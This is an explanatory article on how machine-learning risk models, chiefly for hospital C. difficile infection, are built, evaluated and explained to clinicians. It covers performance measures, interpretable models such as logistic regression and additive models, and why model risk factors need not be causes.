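# Explaining Machine-Learning Risk Predictions to Clinicians and Other Experts

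## How a hospital infection risk model works and who reads it

A risk prediction model estimates how likely a person is to have a particular outcome, such as catching an infection in hospital. Hospitals and public agencies now build many of these models with machine learning, in which a computer works out the formula from records of past cases. The estimate goes to an expert, such as a doctor or caseworker, who has to decide what to do about it. Explaining the model means telling that person how it arrives at its estimates, in a form that they can use and that lets them dispute the model when it is wrong.

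Daily prediction of *Clostridioides difficile* infection in hospital inpatients is a good case to learn from because the task is narrow and the best-documented models are fairly simple. Their developers have also published what happened when the models moved from old records to live hospital data, which few developers do.

### The infection and the case for prediction

*C. difficile* (*Clostridium difficile* in older papers) is a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and inflammation of the colon. Most cases occur while a person is taking antibiotics or soon afterwards, according to *About C. diff*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The UK government's technical report *Increase in Clostridioides difficile infections (CDI)* describes how antibiotics disturb the normal gut bacteria, after which *C. difficile* can take over the large intestine and produce toxins.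 CDC puts a person's risk at 7 to 10 times the usual level during a course of antibiotics and the following month. It estimates that *C. difficile* causes almost half a million illnesses and 29,300 deaths a year in the United States. About one patient in six falls ill again within two to eight weeks.

The bacterium lives in stool and spreads by touch, on hands, bedrails and shared thermometers. CDC warns that it can survive on surfaces for months, which makes its routes hard to follow. *Diarrhea-Causing Bacteria Spreading Undetected Through Hospitals*, a news report on research at University of Utah Health, says that in more than half of the potential transmissions, the two patients were not in the hospital at the same time. A patient's risk therefore depends on both how susceptible the patient is and how much of the bacterium is around. Medical records contain a good deal of information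 about susceptibility but rather little about where the bacterium is present and in what amount.

Hospitals can lower the risk by isolating a patient, shortening or changing an antibiotic course, or checking whether a recorded penicillin allergy is real, which may allow a safer drug. These measures take staff time and rooms, and only about one admission in a hundred ends in a hospital-acquired case. *Diagnostic prediction models to identify patients at risk for healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile* (Patterson, Fajnzylber and colleagues, 2024) cites a mean cost of $21,448 per case, so prevention is worth paying for if it reaches the right patients. Vincent Young, an infectious-disease physician who worked on the Michigan model, argued in Health Data Management's *Machine learning, EHR data helping to combat hospital infections* that a hospital could reserve "expensive and potentially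 limited prevention methods" for those who would gain most.

*Artificial intelligence in hospital infection prevention* (El Arab, Almoosa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes detection systems, which find infections already present so that treatment can start early, from prediction systems, which identify patients likely to develop one. The *C. difficile* models are prediction systems, though the distinction is not perfectly clear, because a patient may already carry the bacterium when the score rises.

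### From past admissions to a daily score

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples whose outcomes are already known. In *A Generalizable, Data-Driven Approach to Predict Daily Risk of Clostridium difficile Infection*, Oh, Makar and colleagues (2018) applied it at two large academic hospitals, the University of Michigan Hospitals and Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston.

The model's developers first chose which past admissions to use. Because they wanted to predict infections that patients acquire in hospital, they excluded anyone who tested positive in the first two days, anyone who went home before the third day, and repeat positives within 14 days.

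Each remaining admission needed a label, the outcome the model would predict. The label was whether the patient had a positive laboratory test during the stay. This misses some infections, because the laboratory tests a stool sample only when a clinician orders it, and a patient who picked up the bacterium in hospital but fell ill after going home counts as a negative. The model therefore predicts a diagnosis during the stay, and some of its risk factors may have to do with who gets tested.

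Oh and colleagues built the model's inputs, called features, from nearly everything in the electronic health record except free-text notes. They turned this data into yes-or-no entries, such as whether the patient received a particular drug that day, whether the white blood cell count was high, and whether the patient's age fell within a given band. To capture exposure, they added the patient's location and the "colonisation pressure", a measure of how much *C. difficile* is present among the patients on the ward and in the hospital. Each day of each admission became a row of ones and zeros, with 4,836 entries at Michigan and 1,837 at MGH. The rows differed partly because MGH had no electronic vital signs at the time and recorded each drug under a single code, while Michigan also recorded the drug's main ingredient and class.

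The Boston and Michigan models are logistic regressions. Each feature has a weight, the model adds up the weights of the features that are present, and a fixed formula turns the sum into a number *p* between 0 and 1. During training, the computer adjusts the weights to make the total error on the training data as small as possible. The error is −log *p* for a patient who later tested positive and −log(1 − *p*) for one who did not, so confident mistakes produce large errors. For a patient who became infected, a prediction of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6, while a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.7. With thousands of features, some will coincide with infection in a handful of patients by chance, so the developers added a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (L2 regularisation), which keeps the weights of those features small.

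Doctors who suspect *C. difficile* sometimes start treating it before the test comes back. A model with access to that day's prescriptions could easily "predict" the infection from its treatment, and its results would look excellent despite this flaw. Oh and colleagues therefore removed the data for the day of the sample and the day before it from infected patients' training records.

The developers trained each model on the earlier years of data and tested it on patients from the last year. They chose this over a random split because a hospital will use its model on future patients, and drugs, wards and testing rules change over time. The model scores each patient daily, and the developers averaged these scores over the stay to smooth out jumps. They set the alert threshold at the 95th percentile, which flags roughly the highest-scoring 5% of patients, and counted a patient as high risk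 if their score ever crossed it.

### What the performance figures mean

The main performance measure reported is usually the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model scores a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With an AUC of 0.75, the infected patient has the higher score in three out of four such pairs.

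The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it does not depend on the hospital's alert threshold. Two other measures describe the alerts. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients whom the model flags. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the infection. The invented counts below are for a hospital with 10,000 admissions and 100 infections.

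| | Later tested positive | Did not test positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 9,430 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity here is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Precision is 30 out of 500, or 6%, so 94 of every 100 alerts are for patients without the infection. That is still six times the precision of picking patients at random. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure in this hospital because the model is correct for 94.6% of patients, while a model that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99%. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but misses more cases. Whether 6% is good enough depends on what follows the alert. It may be enough to justify a second look at an allergy record, but it is a weak reason to withhold an antibiotic that a patient needs.

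Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 2 in 100 of the patients it gives a 2% risk go on to test positive. A model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would make all the probabilities wrong but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. Developers often don't report calibration. Patterson and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of *C. difficile* models and found an AUC in all of them but calibration results in only three. They also judged all 11 to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the developers had selected predictors and handled missing data.

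Developers who report calibration often add a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. When the outcome is rare, a formula that gives every patient the same risk can also score low. Oh and colleagues obtained 0.01 at both hospitals, but infections occurred in 1% of patients, so predicting 1% for everyone would have scored 0.0099. Their better evidence was a plot of predicted against observed risk in five groups of patients, where the two agreed well.

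### Two hospitals, two sets of risk factors

The 2018 study covered 191,014 admissions with 2,141 infections at Michigan, and 65,718 admissions with 552 infections at MGH. On the held-out final year, the AUC was 0.82 at Michigan and 0.75 at MGH. At the 95th-percentile threshold, the models caught 28% of the infections at Michigan and 23% at MGH, with a precision of about 6% and 4%. Early warning is a main purpose of the models, and they caught half of these infections at least five days before a clinician took the sample.

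In the two lists of model weights, a history of *C. difficile* in the past year was among the top risk factors at both hospitals, and younger age and an obstetric stay lowered the predicted risk at both. The rest of the ten strongest factors in each direction differed between the hospitals. *A data-driven approach to predict daily risk of Clostridium difficile infection*, an earlier conference abstract by Makar, Oh and colleagues (2017), reported that locations within the hospital were among the top risk factors at one site and among the protective factors at the other.

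There are several possible reasons, and the published lists don't show which is right. The hospitals have different patients and wards, and their records did not contain the same features. Jenna Wiens, the Michigan computer scientist who co-led the work, told Health Data Management that even the way staff interact with the record system can change the data, which is why each hospital got its own model. Oh and colleagues declined to speculate about causes. They pointed out that many of the features rise and fall together, so it is risky to infer from a feature's weight whether it confers risk.

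Most published models are much smaller. Those in Patterson and colleagues' review used between 2 and 20 weights. The most common predictors were age (in 67% of models), high-risk antibiotics (42%), and earlier hospital stays and earlier *C. difficile* (33% each), all of which any infection specialist would name. A clinician can check a list like that in a minute. The 2018 models use more of the patient's record but are harder to check.

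They are history now, and their successors had a harder test. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, retrained the Michigan model on admissions from 2013 to 2017, with 8,070 features, and ran it on live data from July 2020 to June 2021. They kept the scores hidden from the care teams, so nobody's treatment changed because of them. Among 26,864 admissions and 188 infections the AUC was 0.767, against 0.778 on the previous year's stored records. Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile*, added a live run at MGH over six months of 2021, with an AUC of 0.748 against 0.744 on older records. The ranking held up, then, through a pandemic that had upset both hospitals' routines. The alerts were weaker than the AUCs might suggest. The Michigan model caught 19% of infections at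 a precision of 2.6%, or one correct alert in about 38, and the MGH model caught 21% at 3.5%. (Michigan Medicine has since put a logistic regression of this kind into daily use, as HCPLive (2025) reported.)

Ötles and colleagues also traced the source of the small loss in performance at Michigan. They extracted the 2020–21 admissions again, this time from the cleaned-up research database, and the same model reached an AUC of 0.783. The new year's patients were therefore no harder to rank than the old ones, and the loss came from the live data feed, although the differences were small enough to be chance. The feed had failed on 10 days, and some drug histories differed between the two versions. When the researchers replaced the live medication histories with the stored ones, in data from the first half of the run, the AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. If the feed has lost a patient's last antibiotic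 course, even an explanation that correctly describes how the model calculated her score will be based on a false record.

The live run also produced a Brier score of 0.189. Ötles and colleagues computed it from the highest risk score of each stay, so it is not comparable with the 0.01 from 2018. Fewer than 1% of the patients became infected, so a Brier score of 0.189 is only possible if the peak scores of uninfected patients were typically around 0.4. Ötles and colleagues called the calibration fair, but a doctor who took such a peak for a 40% chance of infection would greatly overestimate the risk. The scores rank patients usefully, but a hospital that wants to show them as probabilities has to rescale them first.

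### Who reads the model, and what they ask

Kamineni and colleagues describe the clinician's side of the system as quite simple. The end user receives only a prediction for each patient. That number is enough to sort a list of patients, but it leaves out most of what readers want to know, and different readers want to know different things.

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on her fourth day in hospital. She had *C. difficile* eight months ago and is now on a broad-spectrum antibiotic (one that acts on many kinds of bacteria) for pneumonia. Overnight her risk score crosses the alert threshold, and her doctor asks why this patient, and why today. If the answer is her age and her earlier infection, he has learnt nothing new, though he may trust the alert more because of it. Clinicians like to see factors they recognise, so some researchers steer their models towards known ones.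 If the answer includes a drug that was ordered but never given, he has good reason to discount the score.

The ward pharmacist, looking at the same patient, wants to know only what the team can change. They can change her antibiotic, and an acid-suppressing drug if she takes one, but not her age or history. The pharmacist needs the changeable features marked, along with a warning that a feature's weight doesn't predict what would happen if the drug were stopped. Erica Shenoy, the infection-control physician who co-led the 2018 study at MGH, said of the model in Health Data Management that "it's not telling us causation".

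An infection-control analyst wants to know what drives risk on the wards, rather than for a particular patient, so that she can decide where to send the cleaning team or which unit's prescribing to audit. If being on a certain ward raises every patient's predicted risk, that ward is worth investigating for her, but the doctor can do little with the information.

Someone also has to approve the model and monitor it, perhaps a statistician on a hospital committee. This reviewer asks about the model's errors, such as why it missed four out of five infections. If a weight has the opposite sign to what medicine would suggest, the reviewer also asks whether that is a discovery or a fault in the data. Shenoy advised other hospitals that they could not simply plug the software in, and that checking it would take epidemiologists, clinicians, computer scientists and information-system specialists working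 together.

These questions call for two kinds of explanation. A local explanation describes a single prediction, such as which features raised this woman's score this morning. A global explanation describes the whole model, including which features matter across all patients and whether they raise or lower the score. The doctor and the pharmacist need local explanations, and the analyst needs a global one. The reviewer needs both, because a global explanation shows odd weights, but finding a faulty data feed may require checking the missed cases one at a time.

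In a logistic regression, the global and local explanations come from the same table of weights. The whole table is the global explanation, and the rows that apply to a given patient on a given day are the local one. The two can look different. A recent *C. difficile* infection is near the top of the table at both hospitals, but it adds nothing to the score of the great majority of patients, who have never had one. A common antibiotic with a modest weight may account for more of a ward's alerts. A table of 8,070 rows is too long to read, so people see only a selection, typically the top ten.

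Other kinds of model have no such table. HealthExec's *Machine learning a key tool for limiting clinical, economic impact* describes a later project whose data included 80,000 *C. difficile* cases. Its most accurate model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and it needed only six hours of data on each patient. The developers ranked the model's strongest factors, with age first, then blood sodium, body mass index and white blood cell count. This ranking is a global explanation. An analyst could start work with it, but a doctor cannot learn from it why the model flagged a particular patient.

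## Models an expert can read directly

A logistic regression, unlike XGBoost, is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read the model itself to see how it reaches its output. "Reading" is easiest to define by what it lets the reader do. A doctor might compute the score by hand from the patient's record, see how much each feature contributes to it, or predict how it would change if an input changed, for instance if the patient started an antibiotic tomorrow.

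A model can allow one of these abilities without the others. A decision tree is a branching series of questions with a predicted risk at the end of each branch. A doctor can take a patient through a tree with 200 branches by answering perhaps eight questions, but would struggle to say what age does in the model, because age may appear in thirty places with different cut-offs. In the Michigan model with 8,070 features, the doctor can look up the weight for any age band, but adding up the score by hand would be impractical. Developers can also force a large collection of trees to raise the score whenever a chosen input rises. The reader then knows which way that input moves the score, but can't compute the score or break it down.

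*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for some of these properties. It classes decision trees under simulatability, meaning a person can work through the whole calculation, and logistic regression under decomposability, meaning each part makes sense by itself. Its third heading, algorithmic transparency, covers methods whose procedure is easy to follow. For example, k-nearest neighbours scores a patient by what happened to the most similar past patients, but it produces no weights for a reviewer to inspect.

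### Logistic regression by hand

An invented model for *C. difficile* has three yes-or-no features. A recent antibiotic has a weight of +1.1, a prior hospital stay +0.7, and age over 75 +0.5. The intercept, which is the starting value for a patient with none of these, is −5.0. All four numbers are on the log-odds scale, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. For a patient with all three factors, the sum is

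−5.0 + 1.1 + 0.7 + 0.5 = −2.7

and the formula that turns log-odds back into a risk gives

*p* = 1/(1 + e^2.7) = 1/(1 + 14.9) = 0.063, or about 6.3%.

The reader can do all three with a model this small. The weights show that the antibiotic contributes most, and the reader can find the score without it by leaving out the 1.1 and adding up the rest. The table shows this calculation for two patients.

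| Other factors | Risk without antibiotic | Risk with antibiotic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior stay and over 75 | 2.2% | 6.3% | 4.1 points |
| None | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.3 points |

The same +1.1 adds about three times as many percentage points for one patient as for the other. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), triple in both rows because e^1.1 is 3.0. Medical papers report this number as an odds ratio, and readers often take it to mean that the risk triples. That is nearly true when the risk is small, but for a patient who starts at 50%, tripling the odds raises the risk only to 75%. A display that shows a clinician "+1.1" is therefore accurate but not very helpful, and showing the risk with and without the factor would be more useful.

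Yes-or-no features suit this kind of model. A measurement such as age is harder to handle because a plain logistic regression multiplies it by a single weight, so going from 30 to 40 changes the log-odds by the same amount as going from 80 to 90. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, which covers 18 models for another hospital infection, warns that this linear assumption may fail for age, blood albumin and the time a catheter has been in place. Cutting measurements into bands, as the Michigan and Boston developers did, avoids the assumption, but somebody has to choose the cut-offs.

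### Point scores and rule lists

Hospitals used risk models long before they had computers at the bedside, so nurses needed whole numbers they could add by hand. The simplest way to make such a point score is to divide the weights of a logistic regression by a common amount and round the results. Dividing the invented weights by 0.5 gives 2.2, 1.4 and 1, so the antibiotic scores 2 points and the other two factors score 1 each.

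| Points | Who has this total | Risk from the exact weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No factor | 0.7% |
| 1 | Prior stay, or over 75 | 1.3% or 1.1% |
| 2 | Antibiotic, or prior stay and over 75 | 2.0% or 2.2% |
| 3 | Antibiotic and prior stay, or antibiotic and over 75 | 3.9% or 3.2% |
| 4 | All three | 6.3% |

Rounding creates some ties here but loses little else. With more features and coarser rounding, it can also rank patients in the wrong order. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points out that well-known intensive care scores, such as SAPS II and APACHE II, have the same additive form.

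A general-purpose score can perform much worse than a model built for the patients it is used on. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* compared several methods on emergency patients. NEWS2 and MEWS, two point scores that staff calculate from vital signs, had AUCs of 0.776 and 0.751, while XGBoost reached about 0.83. Logistic regression, a readable model, had an AUC only 0.015 below XGBoost's, a difference that could be due to chance. The point scores therefore did worse mostly because of their inputs and general purpose, and a readable model trained on these patients made up much of the difference.

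A rule list replaces the arithmetic with an ordered set of conditions, and the first one that fits decides the risk. An invented example:

1. If the patient had *C. difficile* in the past year, the risk is 8%.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is on an antibiotic and over 75, it is 4%.
3. Otherwise, if the patient is on an antibiotic, it is 2%.
4. Otherwise, it is 0.7%.

A rule list is easy to compute by hand, but the effect of a single feature is harder to state, because each rule applies only to patients who matched none of the earlier rules. The 71-year-old woman from the earlier example, who had *C. difficile* eight months ago, gets a risk of 8% from the top rule whether or not she takes an antibiotic. Her pharmacist would therefore find no reason in the list to change the drug, although the antibiotic is what matters for most other patients.

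Short models are also hard to find. The usual method builds a decision tree greedily, choosing the best question at each step without looking ahead. Newer methods search for the best small tree overall. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those explicitly designed to produce a small model take much longer to train.

### Additive models with curves

A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the addition but replaces each weight with a curve. In logistic regression, age contributes its weight times the number of years. In a GAM, it contributes whatever the age curve reads at that age, and the curve can be flat, bend or jump. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms for selected pairs of features and called the result GA2M. For a yes-or-no outcome the formula is

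log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is the intercept, *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, and *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface that gives the extra contribution of features *i* and *j* together. If every *f*ⱼ is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression.

The most widely used version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), builds the curves from small decision trees. Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm takes one feature, such as age, and fits a very small tree that predicts the model's current errors from age alone. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to the age curve, then moves to the next feature, cycling through all of them, often thousands of times. Each tree at this stage uses only one feature, whereas a single XGBoost tree can combine age with blood pressure and a drug. The sum of all the age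 trees therefore depends only on age and fits on one graph.

After fitting the single curves, the algorithm ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors, and keeps the best few. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), trained a GA2M on pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model used 46 features and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the spread of the results to draw error bars. They also centered each curve at an average of zero over the patients, so a value above zero means more risk than average.

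Each graph shows a feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis. A pair of features appears as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is flat at about −0.25 up to age 50, crosses zero near 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds. About 11% of the patients died, which is −2.1 in log-odds. If every other term were zero, an 86-year-old with that fever would have log-odds of roughly −2.1 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.75, a risk of about 32%. The reader adds up the contributions as before, but takes the values from graphs instead of a table.

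The older way to fit a GAM uses splines, smooth curves that are easier to read but can miss sudden changes. Caruana and colleagues' age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86, and they suggested that the one at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. They attributed a drop in risk above age 100 to the tiny number of patients that old. A jagged curve may show something real that a smooth one hides, but readers may also find reasons for what is only noise. The error bars help, although Caruana and colleagues call them "pseudo" error bars. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) is a recent attempt to put proper confidence intervals on such curves.

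### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, and part of the dispute is about how much accuracy they would lose as a result. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on two tasks. The first used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 4,352 kept for testing. The second was to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of going home, using 3,956 features, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

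| AUC | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

GA2M scored higher on pneumonia than both black boxes, random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many trees. On readmission it tied with LogitBoost. Most of the gain over logistic regression came from the curves, and the pairs added only 0.003 or 0.004. The pneumonia differences are small enough that chance may have played a part. The table also omits neural networks, which in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, a gain that would put them roughly level with GA2M.

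The result has held up in newer work with a similar design. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used 387,407 emergency visits to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient, training on patients from earlier years and testing on later ones. Two hours after arrival, the AUC was 0.742 for logistic regression, 0.817 for an EBM and 0.821 for black-box boosted trees. The EBM closed about 95% of the gap between logistic regression and the boosted trees. The remaining difference of 0.004 was statistically significant, but it means the boosted trees correctly ordered four more pairs of patients in a thousand.

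When logistic regression is the only readable model in a comparison, the black box's lead varies much more. Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026), in *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, predicted death within a year for 12 million adults in Ontario, mostly from age and yes-or-no diagnoses. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.926, and the best black box, CatBoost, had 0.933. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, which used only vital signs from the first day in intensive care, reports 0.728 for logistic regression and 0.803 for XGBoost. The gap is probably larger there because a very low pulse and a very high one are both dangerous, and logistic regression's single weight for pulse cannot represent that, whereas a curve can. A black box's large lead over logistic regression is therefore weak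 evidence against interpretable models in general.

The two Ontario models differed more in calibration. Logistic regression's predicted risks differed from the observed risks by 0.22 percentage points on average, and CatBoost's by 0.03. Only 1% of the population died, so the difference matters to anyone who uses the predicted risk itself.

Black boxes have a clearer advantage when they can use the whole sequence of events in a record. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports results on EHRSHOT, a public set of hospital records. CLMBR, a neural network pretrained on a large body of records, averaged an AUC of 0.824 for long stays, readmissions and intensive-care admissions, compared with 0.719 for logistic regression. Logistic regression was better at predicting new diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.749 compared with 0.707 for CLMBR.

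*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.931 for liver cancer with an even larger network, of 2.4 billion parameters. The better of two boosted-tree models reached 0.743. The comparison included no interpretable model, but one would have had to beat the boosted trees by a wide margin to come close to the network.

A GA2M also has no term for three features acting together. If a drug were dangerous only for elderly patients with kidney failure, the model could only approximate that risk. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data where interactions among three or more features dominate.

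Many published comparisons are too small to show which kind of model predicts better. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* found AUCs of 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost in 78 patients, and reports that the study could not have reliably detected a difference smaller than about 0.031. Reviews that pool such studies have mixed results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, found averages of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which covers leaks after stomach-cancer surgery, found 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression, but the machine-learning figure comes from only two studies.

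Developers sometimes choose a black-box model even when a readable one performs comparably. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, a sparse linear model performed about as well as XGBoost. The developers deployed XGBoost, partly because it handles missing values well and partly because a post hoc method could explain its predictions.

Models are also sometimes called interpretable when only their inputs are easy to read. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, compared models built on counts of each patient's diagnoses and drugs with a pipeline of language models that are small by today's standards. The count-based models had the higher AUC on five of eight tasks, and Gao and colleagues recommend them partly for their interpretability. The counts are easy to read, but the models that turned them into predictions were LightGBM,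 another boosted-tree method, and TabPFN, a neural network. Both are black boxes, and the researchers needed a post hoc method to find out which counts influenced LightGBM's predictions.

### When there are thousands of weights

Even a linear model is hard to interpret when it has thousands of features, because its table of weights is too long to read. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had 4,456 terms, so they sorted the terms separately for each patient and showed those that raised the risk most. They report that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient.

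One example is a patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%. The top four terms are 40 inpatient visits in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. The next two are large amounts of amoxicillin (an antibiotic) and verapamil (a heart drug). These six terms plausibly describe someone who is often ill, but they add only 1.5 to the log-odds, which must rise by nearly 5 to get from the average risk of 8.9% to 93%. About 70% of the rise therefore comes from other terms, which are not listed.

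The list also counts a visit last month four times, once in each visit count, and how the model divides the credit among those counts is largely arbitrary. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the general point that when components of an additive model are correlated, there is no unique way to split the effect between them.

The Michigan *C. difficile* model must have a version of this problem, because it records a drug under its own code, its main ingredient and its class. Suppose the three entries always occurred together and had a joint effect of 1.1. The penalty on squared weights would then favour splitting the effect among them, because a single weight of 1.1 has a square of 1.21, while three weights of 0.37 have squares that sum to about 0.4. A pharmacist who looked up the drug by name would see only a third of its effect on the score.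 To read the table properly, she would have to add up the related rows, and someone would have to tell her which rows those are.

Even the people who build these models can misread log-odds. Caruana and colleagues describe another patient whose six cancer-related drugs together added just over 1.5 to the log-odds of readmission, and they write that this triples the odds. The correct factor is more than four, since e^1.5 is about 4.5.

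### Whether doctors can read the curves

Interactions make a curve harder to use because the reader has to combine it with other graphs. In the pneumonia model, the age curve shows risk rising with age, which holds for patients without cancer. The heat map for age and cancer shows the opposite for patients with cancer, with the highest risk among the youngest. A doctor who read only the age curve would underestimate the risk the model gives a 25-year-old with cancer. The asthma term, which lowers the predicted risk of death, can be read on its own and is easy to spot.

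In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors can read such graphs. They trained a GA2M on intensive-care records to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. Twelve doctors from a German university hospital watched a ten-minute video about the method and then worked through eight of the model's graphs. Four graphs showed a single feature and four showed a pair of features. Two of each kind agreed with medical knowledge and two contradicted it.

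The doctors first read values off the graph and got 91% right. They then judged statements about its shape, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30, and got 83% right. Guessing would get half right, so if the doctors guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew the answer about two times in three. Their median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues concluded that doctors can interpret the graphs but may overestimate how well they do it. The percentages are rough because the study tested only twelve doctors from one department and used a home-made questionnaire.

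The doctors found graphs of feature pairs no harder to read than single-feature curves, which surprised the researchers. The doctors complained most about heat maps with faint colours and curves that rose and fell with small changes in the input. Whether they could read a graph depended on its shape, so one GA2M may be much harder to read than another of the same form.

Reducing the model to a size that doctors could review lowered its predictive performance. With all 714 available features, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network on the same task (0.870). Hegselmann and colleagues cut it to 34 features and 34 pairs, and the AUC fell to 0.850, about the same as a logistic regression with all 714 features. A logistic regression restricted to the same 34 features had an AUC of only 0.794, so the curves still improved the predictions.

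The doctors also chose which of the eight graphs they would keep in a model for real patients. Their agreement was no better than chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is what random answers would give and 1 is perfect agreement. Some kept most of the graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they already knew.

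## What a risk factor in a model means, and how an expert can challenge it

The German doctors who could not agree on which graphs to keep had to judge whether each curve was readable. They also had to decide what it meant for the risk to rise or fall with a feature, which has several possible interpretations.

Suppose a *C. difficile* model gives an antibiotic a positive weight. By itself, the model supports only the claim that patients on the drug test positive more often than patients who match them on the model's other features. A doctor might also take the weight to mean that the drug causes infections, or that stopping it today would lower this patient's risk. The weight could also come from how the hospital works, for instance if doctors are quicker to test patients on that drug. Each of these other interpretations needs evidence from outside the model.

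The team can't always change a cause. An antibiotic course that ended three weeks ago may have caused today's risk by disturbing the patient's gut bacteria, but it is too late to cancel it.

### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Reading a model's risk factors as causes can lead to badly wrong conclusions. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a heart-disease model trained on over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure tablets, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. If the user changes only the tablet entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. The tablets are very unlikely to be raising her risk. She probably takes them because of earlier high blood pressure, which the model does not include and which also damages the heart. This is confounding, where a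 third factor affects both the predictor and the outcome.

Adding more features does not always help. A model of 17 million adults in the United Kingdom gave current smokers a lower risk of dying from Covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so part of smoking's harm was counted as an effect of respiratory disease. Van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and that France almost left smokers out of its shielding measures, although the study had warned against interpreting its results causally.

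A feature's weight therefore depends on which other features are in the model. Caruana and colleagues say that some of their curves would also change if they added or removed a feature and retrained the model. Adding a feature to the model does not change a drug's effect on a patient, so in general the drug's weight does not measure that effect.

Even a correct risk does not show whom to treat. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targeting by baseline risk from targeting by expected benefit. If *Y*(1) is the outcome with the treatment, *Y*(0) the outcome without it, and *X* what the hospital knows about the patient, the second rule is to treat when

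E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*] > *t*

where higher values of *Y* are better and *t* is the smallest benefit worth the cost. In an invented example, changing the antibiotic would lower one patient's infection risk from 8% to 7.5% and another's from 4% to 2%. A list sorted by risk puts the first patient on top, but the pharmacist would do more good by starting with the second.

### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s, a large American project on cost-effective care trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and keeps them away from hospital infections.

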